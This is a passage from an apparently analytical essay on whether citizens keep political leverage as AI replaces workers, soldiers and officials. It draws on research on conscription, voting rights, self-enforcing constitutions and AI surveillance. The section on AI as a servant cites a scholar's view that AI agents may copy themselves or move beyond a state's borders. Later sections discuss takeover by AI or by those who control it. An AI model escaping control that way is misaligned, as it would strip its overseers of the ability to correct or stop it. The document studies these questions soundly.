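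That threat may weaken. Anthropic reported in September that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how much research would continue during a strike. A walkout could stop that 26% too if Claude's work needs human supervision, but if the supervision is mostly a formality, managers might be able to do it themselves.

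### Proposals for bargaining over AI

Unions and their allies want to use workers' current leverage to secure rules about how employers introduce AI. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The paper argues that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against displacement. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to join a union and bargain collectively.

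Few of the workers most exposed to AI could use such a right soon. Ramamurti notes that only 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and that membership is especially low in the sectors most exposed to AI. He suggests bargaining across whole sectors. California already has a Fast Food Council, where representatives of workers and employers can set binding standards on pay, conditions and safety. A similar council could set rules for AI in computer programming or finance.

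Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* proposes a weaker right for more people. Companies with at least 500 employees, which employ more than half of the American workforce, would have to warn workers about any AI system that affected their pay, hours or conditions, consult their elected representatives before introducing it, and give a final decision in writing. Workers could delay the system and make the company explain itself, but the company would still decide. Workers who disliked the decision would need some other way to change it, such as a strike.

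Ramamurti reports that labour groups in Norway have supported automation in exchange for guarantees about training, wages or help in moving to new jobs. Employers have a reason to make these deals while unions can still obstruct the new technology. Once unions can no longer do so, the guarantees may be worth less, unless the law or a continuing need for workers makes employers keep them.

Sectoral rules suit structural harms better than agreements with single firms. A council with power over the whole accountancy profession could require every firm to train beginners, so that no firm would lose out to its rivals by training them. In the simple model of a ruler or firm deciding whether to concede, such a rule raises the penalty for refusing, *D*, and does not depend on how much a strike would cost. It would still protect beginners after firms had stopped needing accountants, as long as someone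 enforced it.

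## Soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders

A rule that firms must train beginners works only if somebody enforces it, and governments have always relied on people to enforce their rules. This reliance gives the population two separate checks on government. A government that needs millions of recruits for a war may have to offer them something in return, such as the vote. The people who carry out its orders can also refuse, even if there are only a few thousand of them. New weapons reduced the need for recruits decades before AI, so researchers can study what happened to people's rights afterwards. They cannot yet study the loss of refusal in the same way, because no government has managed without people to carry out its orders.

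### Why great powers stopped needing mass armies

For most of history, nobody could have fed an army of millions, because food had to come by cart or from the surrounding farms. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012) that railways removed this limit in the nineteenth century. Missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made armies of that size less useful.

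They tested this on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, counting only the years in which each was at war. After 1859, when France became the first country to make significant use of railways in a war, armies were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points. That share fell back to roughly its earlier level after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. The evidence for the decline is weaker than for the rise, because great powers fought few wars after 1970 and a country might buy missiles because it already wants a smaller army.

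Onorato and colleagues found no general increase in army size after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army by turning subjects into citizens who would fight for their nation. Until the late nineteenth century, wealthy men in most of Europe could avoid service through an exemption or by paying for a replacement. Governments began to conscript the middle classes in large numbers only once railways had made huge armies practical. The demand for soldiers therefore seems to have come mainly from technology, and further changes in technology could remove it.

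### What conscripts received in return

Taxes on the rich rose steeply during the world wars, according to figures Kenneth Scheve gives in Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Before the First World War, most countries taxed inheritances, but never at more than 15%. Countries that mobilised mass armies for that war adopted top income tax rates of more than 70%, and in some countries the top rate passed 90% during the Second World War.

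Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy so that the burden of war would be shared more fairly. Their later article, *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, compares this explanation with the spread of the vote, using inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did. This counts against the expectation that votes alone will win expensive concessions from the rich.

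It is less clear that conscripts got these taxes by bargaining. Scheve says in the interview that the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most. Democracies with strong beliefs about equal treatment tended to raise taxes more than other countries, which looks more like the result of an appeal to fairness than of a threat to stop fighting. But the appeal also depended on the state's need for soldiers, because people can't claim compensation for fighting if nobody asks them to fight.

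Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and concluded that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Alesina, Reich and Riboni, who argue that elites provided public goods and took less for themselves when they began to conscript mass armies. Governments could also make people more willing to fight without giving them much. The same elites tried to make the population more alike and more attached to the nation, much as the rulers Paglayan describes used schools to teach obedience.

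### How a war could win people the vote

Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, offer a theory of why an elite might give conscripts the vote instead of money. Officers cannot easily tell how hard each soldier is fighting, so the elite has to make victory worth the effort to soldiers. It can promise to share its income after the war, but it could later break that promise, just as it could break a promise made to stop a revolution. In both cases, the vote solves the problem by giving people a say in how income is shared later.

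Suppose, with invented figures, that an elite can either pay its soldiers or grant the vote, and that its choice depends on the danger from abroad. Soldiers will fight hard in return for payments that cost the elite 20 a year. Granting the vote would cost the elite 25, because voters would demand more. After the war there is a 30% chance of another one, which the country would lose if the elite had not paid its soldiers what it promised.

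| Yearly loss if defeated | Expected loss from cheating in peacetime | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Offers nothing |
| 30 | 9 | Gives soldiers the vote |
| 80 | 24 | Pays soldiers and keeps power |

In the top row, the elite would lose less from defeat than from paying the soldiers. In the middle row, victory is worth paying for, but the elite would later save 20 by breaking its promise to pay and risk only 9. The soldiers can foresee this, so only the vote will persuade them to fight. In the bottom row, breaking the promise is too dangerous for the elite, so the soldiers believe it and the elite does not need to share power.

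Ticchi and Vindigni use this reasoning to explain why Germany built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and the United States extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson credit the German outcome to a well-organised working class, so this case does not favour either theory. Ticchi and Vindigni also list countries that introduced universal suffrage during or soon after major wars, including Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. These four were neutral in the First World War, although they had reason to fear being drawn in.

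*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test. It estimated how often governments extended the vote to poorer men in countries where some men still could not vote. Without conscription, the chance in any year was about 1.5%, whether or not the country was at war. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. Over a four-year war, those rates imply about a 40% chance of an extension with conscription and 6% without it.

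Conscription had no such connection with votes for women, whom almost no country drafted. This makes it less likely that general wartime pressure for reform explains the result. Canada, for example, linked the vote to service in 1917 by giving it to everyone in its armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. But the analysis includes only 47 extensions of the vote, so a few cases could strongly affect the result.

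Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that countries with conscription became democracies more often just after wars, when soldiers came home, as they should have if governments had mainly feared revolt by armed men. Nor did they find that conscription led to democracy in the fuller sense, which requires an elected government that answers to voters or a legislature. Soldiers seem to have received the vote as compensation for the danger they faced, and it did not always bring them much power, as German men found after 1871.

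### The vote survived the end of conscription

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France, Italy and Spain followed after the Cold War. None of these countries took the vote away from the people they no longer needed as soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in the late 1940s and has remained a democracy. If the vote had depended on a continuing need for recruits, we would expect at least some of these countries to have restricted it.

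Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscript armies were no more likely to survive than other democracies. Military service may therefore help people win the vote without being necessary to keep it. The finding is some of the best evidence that rights can outlast the leverage that produced them.

The survival of democracies that ended conscription does not refute the leverage argument as a whole, because their governments still relied on people's work and taxes, and on human police and officials. If American elites had tried to abolish elections in 1973, they would have risked strikes and a tax revolt even though they no longer needed draftees. The end of conscription shows that democracy can survive the loss of one kind of dependence, but AI might remove several kinds within a few decades, and no country has been through that.

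High taxes on the rich were less durable than the right to vote. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, describes how supporters of progressive taxes ended up on the defensive as memories of the wars faded. Voters could still have elected governments that promised high taxes on the rich, but the argument that had persuaded majorities no longer worked as well. Other changes, such as the growing ease of moving money abroad, may also have contributed. Still, people who lose leverage may keep a right but find it less useful for winning anything expensive.

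### Refusing to carry out orders

A government with a small professional army does not need many recruits, but it still needs its soldiers and police to obey. They can stop an order at once by refusing it, whereas taxpayers and voters may need months or years to have any effect. The possibility of refusal also makes repression less certain than in the simple model of a ruler's decision.

Refusal is a limited way to correct structural harms because it mostly protects people who are demanding a remedy, and they still need some way to get it. Police officers can refuse to break up a demonstration by young people who want to become accountants, much as some of Chicago's police stood back during the strikes of the 1880s, but the officers cannot make accountancy firms train anyone.

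Ingesson and colleagues describe how part of the French army tried to overthrow President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s and failed because conscripts would not obey their immediate superiors. They also describe how conscripts helped to carry out the 1973 coup against Chile's elected government. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces still overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Across all the democracies in the data, conscription made no detectable difference to the risk of a coup.

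The French case therefore seems to have been an exception. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts do not always oppose coups, and that those who do cannot easily coordinate in a well-functioning army. They think officers' attitudes matter more than how the army recruits its soldiers. This evidence does not support the assumption, sometimes made in the leverage argument, that human soldiers dependably protect the public.

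An imaginary garrison of 1,000 soldiers, ordered to fire on a crowd, illustrates the difficulty of coordinating a refusal. Fifty soldiers will refuse whatever the others do. Another 400 will refuse once they see 50 others refuse, and the remaining 550 will refuse once they see 400 do so, so everyone refuses. But if the commander leaves the first 50 in barracks, the other 950 all fire, even though their misgivings are the same.

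Automation could have the same effect as leaving those 50 behind. If machines did most of the garrison's work and needed only 40 operators, the government could choose all 40 from the 550 most obedient soldiers. Those soldiers would refuse only after seeing 400 others refuse, which could not happen in a garrison of 40. A government could therefore remove most of the risk of refusal long before it had automated every job.

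### Officials, leakers and whistleblowers

Civil servants can also refuse orders, delay them, or tell the public about them. Amsterdam's city government developed an AI system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people with non-Dutch or non-Western nationalities. City officials ended the project after several bias audits.

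*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares SlimmeCheck with five AI systems that governments or private customers use in policing, war and public transport. SlimmeCheck was the only one of the six that officials had formally dismantled. It was also a pilot run by a city willing to test it and publish the results, so the city's staff did not have to defy anybody. An official who found the same fault in a secret police system would have taken a much greater risk by reporting it.

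Leaks help people notice a harm. Sania and colleagues used leaked screenshots, testimony to tribunals, accounts from government employees and developers, and official documents to find out how the six systems worked. A ministry that replaced most of its staff with AI would have fewer people who knew what it was doing and might object. However, one person with access to a digital system can copy far more than a clerk could once have carried out of an archive.

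A leak does not itself compel a government to change anything. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for an American intelligence agency, gave journalists documents about its surveillance programmes. Stopping the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records still required legislators willing to act on the leak, and Congress ended it two years later.

### What AI has changed so far

The comparison by Sania and colleagues, based mostly on sources they examined in the summer of 2025, suggests that AI has taken over more of the surveillance than of the use of force. Flock Safety, an American company, has licence-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Thirteen British police forces use vans with facial recognition cameras on the street. Both systems do work that would otherwise take many officers, but the police still have to stop and arrest people.

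The same is true in more repressive settings. Moscow's metro introduced a facial recognition system called Sfera so that passengers could pay their fares more easily. By 2022 it had helped the police find and detain 141 people for protesting. Some past protesters reported that officers also arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet begun. The system made these people easier to find, but it could not have detained them if the police had refused.

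A government does not need very capable AI to reduce the number of people involved in repression. In China's Xinjiang region, where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a policing platform combines information from cameras, phones, medical records and other sources. Its cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom the platform marked for detention.

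People can also remain part of a process without exercising much judgement. The Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets. According to the military, analysts checked that each target met its criteria and those of international law. Investigative reports describe analysts who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that he was male, although the system misidentified about 10% of people. Such an analyst could in theory refuse to approve a strike, but would know very little that might give him a reason to.

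This may weaken refusal sooner than fully autonomous weapons do. A police officer ordered to arrest a woman for attending a march knows what he is being asked to do and can decide that it is wrong. If a system merely marks her as a security risk, he may assume that somebody else has a good reason for the arrest. Each person sees only a small part of the decision, and perhaps none of them feels responsible for it.

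Sania and colleagues looked for features that help authoritarian practices and left for later work any features that might restrain those practices. Their comparison therefore can't show whether AI has made security forces more obedient overall. It does show that human checks have also weakened outside dictatorships. For example, police who search Flock Safety's data must record why, but investigators found that the entries were often too vague to audit properly.

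### Whether AI would be a reliable servant

The legal scholar Scott Veitch expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run (*Algorithmic A-Legality*, 2025). He points out that these states control people partly through fear of punishment, and that nobody can imprison or frighten an AI agent. An AI agent can at best imitate a person's loyalty to a nation or party, and it may be able to copy itself or move beyond the state's borders. AI may add to the insecurity by leaving these states with many unemployed and discontented citizens.

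Veitch offers no data for this, and the argument has gaps. A ruler does not need to frighten a machine if engineers can test it, retrain it or switch it off. Imitation loyalty would be good enough if the system behaved predictably. Human servants are not very dependable either, as shown by the elected governments that lost power to their own officers. His argument applies best to highly autonomous agents and less well to systems that follow simple rules, such as the one in Xinjiang.

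His objection may still be right about the transition. If AI agents are unpredictable, a cautious ruler will keep people to supervise them who can refuse orders. This would slow the loss of leverage for as long as the agents remained unpredictable.

But unreliable AI is a poor substitute for a soldier with a conscience. Soldiers usually refuse to fire because they sympathise with the crowd or think the order is wrong. A malfunctioning system might fail to fire when ordered, or fire without an order. Its failures could endanger the ruler without giving the public any influence over him. Veitch himself does not expect citizens to benefit, since he thinks democracies will also be unable to control autonomous AI.

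### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could also train AI systems in government service to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as many armies require their soldiers to do. Sania and colleagues argue more generally that rules for users are not enough, because users can ignore them. They recommend that developers build technical safeguards into the systems and assume that governments may later use them for other purposes. Sfera, for example, began as a way to pay for the metro.

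A law-abiding AI would have some advantages over human soldiers in refusing illegal orders. It would have no career or family to protect. Copies of the same model would probably respond to an order similarly, so refusal would not depend on a few soldiers being brave enough to go first. The officers who overthrew Chile's government in 1973 could not have used machines that reliably obeyed the constitution to carry out their coup.

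The similarity of the copies is also a weakness, because a method that made one copy accept an unlawful order might work on all of them. Anyone who could retrain or replace the model could remove its refusal altogether, which would be easier than changing the minds of 100,000 soldiers. The safeguard would therefore work only if the people it was meant to restrain could not alter the model on their own. Courts or a legislature might need the power to inspect the model and approve any changes.

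Governments may be more willing to accept such limits now than later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the people who control very advanced AI as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. It argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to advance extremely fast. A president who still depends on human soldiers gives up little by agreeing that the machines replacing them should obey the law, while a president who already commands obedient machines would be giving up power he already has.

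Even an AI that always obeyed the law would not prevent harms that the law permits. A Russian law of 2022 restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services, so an AI that obeyed it could still help to find protesters. In the imagined country where an automated system moves families from town to town, the moves are legal and residents have no legal right of appeal. A human driver who saw a family crying on the pavement might refuse to load their furniture, but a machine trained to refuse only unlawful orders would load it.

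## Votes, courts and constitutions when citizens are no longer needed

The residents of the country with the automated housing system have no leverage over the ministry that runs it, but they can still vote. If they elect a party that promises a right of appeal, a minister from that party will take over the ministry, whether or not the people who voted for her have jobs.

Rich democracies already have many voters whose work nobody needs. Most people over 70 have retired and no army would recruit them, yet politicians court them and hesitate to cut their pensions. This is hard to explain by anything pensioners could withhold besides their votes. The comparison has limits, since younger workers expect to draw a pension one day, and in France they have gone on strike over pension reforms. But pensioners show that a vote can be worth a lot to someone with little bargaining leverage of their own.

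Powerful people also rely on formal rules. A general commands an army because his subordinates accept his rank, and a shareholder controls a distant factory because courts treat her as its owner. AI could make formal power more reliable. Officials who dislike a new policy can delay it for years, but a machine that carried out the minister's instructions exactly would reduce such delays. On this view, automation might bring what governments do closer to what voters chose.

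### Rules that enforce themselves

A president who commands the army could ignore a written constitution. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, argues that democracy is stable only if officials have their own reasons to respect its limits. They have such a reason when a limit is self-enforcing, meaning that powerful actors obey it because each expects the others to punish a breach. Weingast treats protecting rights as a coordination problem among citizens, whose differences make it hard for them to act together.

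In a hypothetical country, the president wants to seize property worth 4 from the southerners. The southerners would lose 1 by resisting, and the northerners would lose 1 by helping them. If both groups resist, the president loses power and the southerners keep their property, but he stays in power if only one group resists.

| | Northerners resist | Northerners do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Southerners resist** | President falls; each group loses 1 | President stays; south loses 5, north loses 0 |
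| **Southerners do nothing** | President stays; south loses 4, north loses 1 | President stays; south loses 4, north loses 0 |

The southerners will resist only if they expect the northerners to join them. The northerners would save 1 by staying at home, but a president who got away with this might take 4 from them next. If they think the chance of that is more than one in four, resisting is worth it. The president could try to divide the groups by offering the northerners half of what he takes. Staying at home would then leave them 3 better off for now, so they would resist only if they put the chance of being next above three in four.

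The same president could therefore lose power or get away with the seizure, depending on what each group expects the other to do. A clear rule helps the groups act together. If the constitution forbids any seizure without a court order, everyone can see whether he has broken it, but if it forbids only "unreasonable" seizures, the northerners may decide that this one was a tax and therefore allowed.

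Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a model they first published in 2012, in which two buyers deal with a seller who may cheat them. The buyers have no police to call, and only a boycott by both does the seller enough damage to deter him. Each buyer joins the boycott even when only the other has lost money, because she wants the threat of a joint boycott to protect her in future.

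The buyers may honestly disagree about what counts as cheating, so they need a court or similar institution to decide. Its decisions have to be public, clear and fairly stable, or neither buyer can predict what the other will do. It also has to be neutral, because a buyer who suspects that it favours the other has less reason to give up trade when it rules that someone has cheated. Hadfield and Weingast note that the model could equally describe citizens trying to restrain a sovereign.

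### Why losers wait for the next election

Elections raise a similar puzzle, because the losers could fight and the winners could refuse to hold another one. Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, answers that both sides may do better by taking turns. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses*, which explains his work for general readers, notes that everyone knows the rules and roughly when the next election will be, but nobody knows who will win it. Today's losers therefore have a reason to wait for the next election.

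An invented example shows how this works and how automated force could upset it. Two parties compete for power, and each has an even chance of winning any future election. The winner gets 70 a term and the loser gets 30, so each can expect 50 a term in future. If either party fights instead, the total falls permanently from 100 to 70 a term, and the victor takes all of it. The table gives what each party can expect over five terms, starting just after an election.

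| | Elections continue | They fight with even chances | They fight, and the government has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party in government | 270 | 175 | 332.5 |
| Party in opposition | 230 | 175 | 17.5 |

When two parties have even chances, both prefer elections to fighting. If the government has police machines that obey it unconditionally, the opposition has even less reason to fight. But the government now does better by cancelling elections, because it no longer fears what the opposition could do.

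In this calculation, the government holds elections because its opponents could fight back, not because it needs anyone's work. An opposition party might keep that ability in a fully automated economy if some of the machines would refuse to act against it, and it might lose that ability while everyone still had a job.

Parties may also take turns in office without doing much for anyone else. Przeworski points out that his argument would still work if a coin toss decided who governed, but a government chosen that way would have no reason to please the public. A peaceful transfer of power therefore does not by itself show that people can get a remedy.

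Przeworski thinks voting adds something a coin toss could not, which he calls "flexing muscles". Where people are about equally strong and equally armed, counting votes is an easy way to find out who would win a civil war, so the losers know they would probably lose a fight too. But he accepts that votes stop measuring this once fighting is done by professionals with advanced weapons. Elections would still reveal what people want and what would make them revolt, which dictators need secret police to discover.

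This seems to support the leverage argument, since with automated forces, military strength would hardly depend on how many people could fight. Yet elections still decided who governed after democracies gave up mass armies, so the number of potential fighters can't be the only reason officials obey election results. Other reasons may include soldiers' own respect for the results, whereas automated forces would act in accordance with them only if someone designed them to.

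### Who would punish a breach

These theories explain why officials obey a rule they expect others to enforce, but do not specify who enforces it or how. Hadfield and Weingast allow for many kinds of punishment, including disapproval, withdrawal of cooperation or trade, retaliation and official force.

If the northerners and southerners can bring down the president only by stopping work and refusing to pay taxes, automation removes the threat. Even if they read the constitution the same way and resisted together on the first day, the president would stay in power. In the table, "President falls" would change to "President stays", and he would take the 4. Knowing this, the two groups would probably not resist at all.

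The punishment could instead come from other people within the state. For example, the president, the legislature and the supreme court could each hold a digital key, and the police machines could be built to obey only orders that carry two of the three. A president who lost an election and refused to leave could not use the machines unless legislators or judges joined him. They would hesitate if they expected the other key-holders to side with the winner, because they might go to prison along with the losing president. Voters would decide whom the key-holders obeyed, and they could do that without jobs.

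Both arrangements fit the theory of self-enforcing rules, but the first would fail as the state stopped needing people, while the second could last indefinitely. Real democracies rely on some mixture of the two, and nobody has measured the proportions. It is therefore uncertain whether the penalty *D* in the simple model of a ruler's decision would survive a fall in leverage.

The second arrangement may not protect everyone, however. Hadfield and Weingast add in a footnote that a legal order has to serve only those who are essential to enforcing it. If their model had a third buyer whose boycott made no difference, the other two could stop the seller from cheating them and still let him cheat her. Similarly, a country could have excellent courts in which judges, legislators and the owners of AI companies enforced one another's rights, while the families in the housing system had no right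 that anyone else needed to defend.

Hadfield and Weingast also doubt that the rule of law can last if only a state agency with a monopoly on force enforces it. They consider the support and cooperation of ordinary citizens critical. If they are right, the key-holders would endanger their own rights by excluding the public. But Hadfield and Weingast's evidence comes from societies where humans enforced the law, and the key-holders might not recognise the danger in time.

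The key-holders could also agree among themselves to cancel elections and share the benefits. Przeworski gives a reason to think such a deal would be hard to keep. No agreement can cover every future event, and whoever decided the cases it left out could use that power to weaken the others. Elections solve this problem by letting the power to decide pass from one side to the other. The key-holders may therefore want elections for their own protection, even if none of them cares about the voters. This reason might weaken if AI systems could write, monitor and enforce much more detailed agreements than people can.

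Przeworski reports some evidence that rivalry protects democracy. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held more than two-thirds of legislative seats. They were most stable when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. Parliamentary democracies had an expected lifespan of 72 years and presidential ones 21, probably because voters rarely defeat a sitting president. Of the presidents who could run again and did, about two in three won. These figures fit the idea that rivals enforce the rules, but they all come from countries that also needed their citizens.

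It is easier to enforce a law against a company than against a government. If a court fines an accountancy firm for refusing to train beginners, the state can force the firm to pay without needing anything from the beginners, provided the government wants to collect the fine. Votes could therefore continue to restrain companies as long as they decided who governed and companies had not gained too much influence over the people elected.

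### Why rich democracies have lasted

Rich countries that become democracies usually stay democratic. Przeworski reports figures, in 1985 dollars, from his research with Fernando Limongi and others. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years, and one between $1,001 and $2,000 about eighteen. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1976. Boix counts 69 breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with an income per person below $2,500 and none above $10,000.

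An automated economy could be far richer than any of these countries. Przeworski (2005) argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium* that democracy survives in rich countries because people have too much to lose by turning against it. A rich country can also redistribute more income without tempting the losers to seize power. In his model, democracy can last without a constitution because the risk of conflict is enough to limit how much income voters redistribute.

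But the link between wealth and democracy may not hold in an automated economy. Nearly all the rich democracies in these figures grew rich through their people's work, so wealth and leverage increased together, and the figures can't show which of the two protected democracy. Przeworski's explanation also depends on the danger of a destructive fight, which would be smaller if a government could arrest its opponents overnight and keep the data centres running.

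Boix considers a different objection, that income protected democracy only because twentieth-century growth also made incomes more equal. He answers that rich countries have eliminated most of the poverty that used to cause riots and coups. He also cites evidence from countries since 1900 that a high level of development cancelled out the harm inequality does to democratic stability. In his scenario of full automation, however, the owners of capital receive all the income from production, which is more unequal than in any country those studies covered.

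Boix also argues that wealthy people tolerate democracy more easily when they can move their assets out of a government's reach. A landowner has to worry about what voters might do to his estate, but the owner of an AI model can take it to another country. Boix sees this as one way AI could help democracy survive. If he is right, though, democracy would survive partly because voters could demand less from the richest people. Such a democracy could last a long time and still be of little use to people who wanted an expensive remedy.

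The record is worse for countries where democracy has already begun to erode. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues, which found that only a fifth of democracies avoided a breakdown once they had started to become more autocratic, and that democracies had become much less resilient since the early 1990s. The one-in-five figure may be too pessimistic about rich countries, because it includes poor ones and because researchers may overlook brief declines that soon reverse. Still, it suggests that voters should not count on repairing a democracy after a government has started to dismantle it.

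Von Knebel expects AI to make such declines more likely. He argues that democracies spread partly because they had practical advantages over dictatorships, such as educated workers, willing soldiers and leaders who received better information. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20%. Automation could remove some of these advantages, and AI might give dictators the information they have usually lacked. This threat is separate from the loss of leverage within a country, because a democracy could fall behind its rivals even if its rules still worked perfectly.

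### How closely governments follow voters

A democracy can survive without giving people what they want. Boix hopes that competition for votes will make politicians deal with the harm AI causes, through a process he calls "re-equilibration". Politicians might pay for retraining, or pass laws that block a technology altogether. If the policy works, tension falls and people remain willing to accept election results.

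Boix attaches two conditions, that the economic shock is not too large or sudden and that politicians remain accountable to the public rather than to a few rich people or industries. Both might fail under rapid automation. Boix, like Drago and Laine, expects AI companies that hire few workers to have less reason to support public spending on people. Voters who cannot get well-paid work may then stop asking for education and demand a share of the money instead, which would set them more directly against the owners.

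American campaign finance suggests that the second condition is already weakening. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of households gave between 10% and 15% of all contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Their donations roughly matched those of trade unions in the 1980s but were four times as large by 2012. A party that once needed unions' money can now raise more from the rich, so workers have lost some leverage over politicians for reasons unrelated to AI.

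Boix also cites the political scientist Larry Bartels, who found that the views of members of Congress were closer to those of their wealthy constituents than to those of poorer ones. This could be true even if money changed nobody's vote, because members of Congress are mostly well off themselves and poorer people are less likely to vote. Rich and poor voters also agree on many issues, so poorer voters may often get what they want without having much influence.

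Bartels's finding is a problem for both sides, because poor Americans have the same vote as rich ones and many do work that employers need, yet neither has given them equal representation. If politicians already give less attention to poor people who can vote and whose work is useful, they could give even less to people who can only vote, though how much less is unknown.

Poorer countries are in a weaker position. Boix expects robots to make it cheaper for companies to bring factories back to rich countries, which could stop or even reverse industrial growth elsewhere. Governments there would then have less money to compensate workers who lose their jobs. Where elections are already unfair or absent, politicians may have no reason to respond at all, especially if AI does the ruling class no harm. People in such a country could lose their leverage because of automation in other countries,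 where they have no vote.

### What the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 can show

Legislators have begun to regulate AI companies directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models, including by fining their developers. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

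The laws show that elected governments can still impose duties on some of the world's richest companies, but not that they could do so if citizens had no leverage. In 2026 governments still need people's work and taxes, so legislators could be expected to pass such laws whether votes work by themselves or depend on that leverage.

The laws also cost the companies less than many remedies for structural harms would. A large developer spends very little to write a safety plan, but it might lose billions in sales if a law reopened the accountancy profession. The accord imposes even less on companies, since they can leave it without a legal penalty. If a legislature forced the industry to give up a large part of its profits, and the companies complied, that would be better evidence of formal power, although workers' leverage might still have helped.

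Clear evidence that votes are enough without bargaining leverage would be a country whose government no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or service, but whose voters still won expensive remedies. No such country exists. Pensioners and oil-rich Norway are partial examples, because their governments still need workers and taxpayers. By the time a clear case appeared, people in that country would already have lost their leverage, so if they had been wrong to think votes would be enough, they could not use that leverage to correct the mistake.

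Laws that legislatures pass now could still have an effect once citizens are no longer needed. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, people accept the burden of punishing a breach only if they expect the rule to last and others to join in. Judges and police who had enforced a right of appeal for 20 years would probably trust one another to uphold it more than if parliament had created it during a crisis. Breaches of a long-standing law would also be easier to recognise.

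The residents of the automated country would be better off if their parliament had created a right of appeal while they still had jobs. To end that right, the housing ministry would have to ask parliament to repeal it, and the residents could vote against any member who agreed. If the ministry stopped obeying the appeal court, the judges could order the police machines to halt the moves. Whether the machines obeyed would depend on who controlled them, and on whether those people still expected to lose something by defying a court.

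## Moral norms that protect people without economic power

People who control police machines might obey a court because they think it would be wrong to abandon the families the court protects. Rich societies already support millions of people who do no paid work. The average OECD country spends roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions, about 2% each on disability and sickness benefits and on family benefits, and 4% to 5% on education. Young children benefit from this spending even though they can't strike, so on this view protection doesn't need leverage.

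These figures show that governments pay, but not why. Something other than moral concern may also protect each group, and automation could remove that protection.

### Pensioners and children

Pensioners have votes and the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves. Most also paid taxes or contributions for decades, so cutting their pensions looks like breaking a contract.

The owners of an automated economy would grow old too, but they wouldn't need a state pension. People who lost their jobs to AI late in life could at least argue that they had paid into the system. A thirty-year-old who had never found work would have no contributions to cite and would have to rely on the vote or on other people's sense of fairness.

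Children have not paid into public programs and cannot vote, but their parents do pay and vote, and the economy will need the children as workers. The American federal government spends several times as much on each older person as on each child. This is only weak evidence that groups who vote get more public money, because the gap exists partly because older people need more medical care and states and cities pay for most schooling. If nobody expected children to become workers, their parents would love them as much as before but would have less bargaining power when they asked for better schools.

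### People with severe disabilities

If protection depends on leverage, the care given to people with severe lifelong disabilities is the hardest case to explain. A man who has never spoken and needs help to eat will probably never work, vote or pay tax. His care may cost more than $100,000 a year, and in rich countries the public often pays for it. Few workers expect to end up in his position, although any of them could have a child with a similar disability.

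Such protection is fairly recent. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, many of them because officials considered them "feeble-minded", and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and then began killing disabled patients. By August 1941 its doctors had gassed about 70,000, and officials calculated how much money and food the killings had saved.

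That month Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings from the pulpit. He warned that a state which killed people for being unproductive could also kill old people and badly wounded soldiers. Hitler halted the gassings a few weeks later, though historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision. Staff went on killing patients by starvation and injection. Galen appealed to his listeners' interests as well as their consciences, and the government needed them to fight a war.

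Willowbrook, a state institution in New York built for about 4,000 people with intellectual disabilities, held about 6,000 by the mid-1960s. Television reports in 1972 showed naked residents in filthy, crowded wards. Parents sued, and in 1975 the state agreed to move most residents to small homes in the community. The residents had no leverage, but their parents could vote, hire lawyers and talk to reporters.

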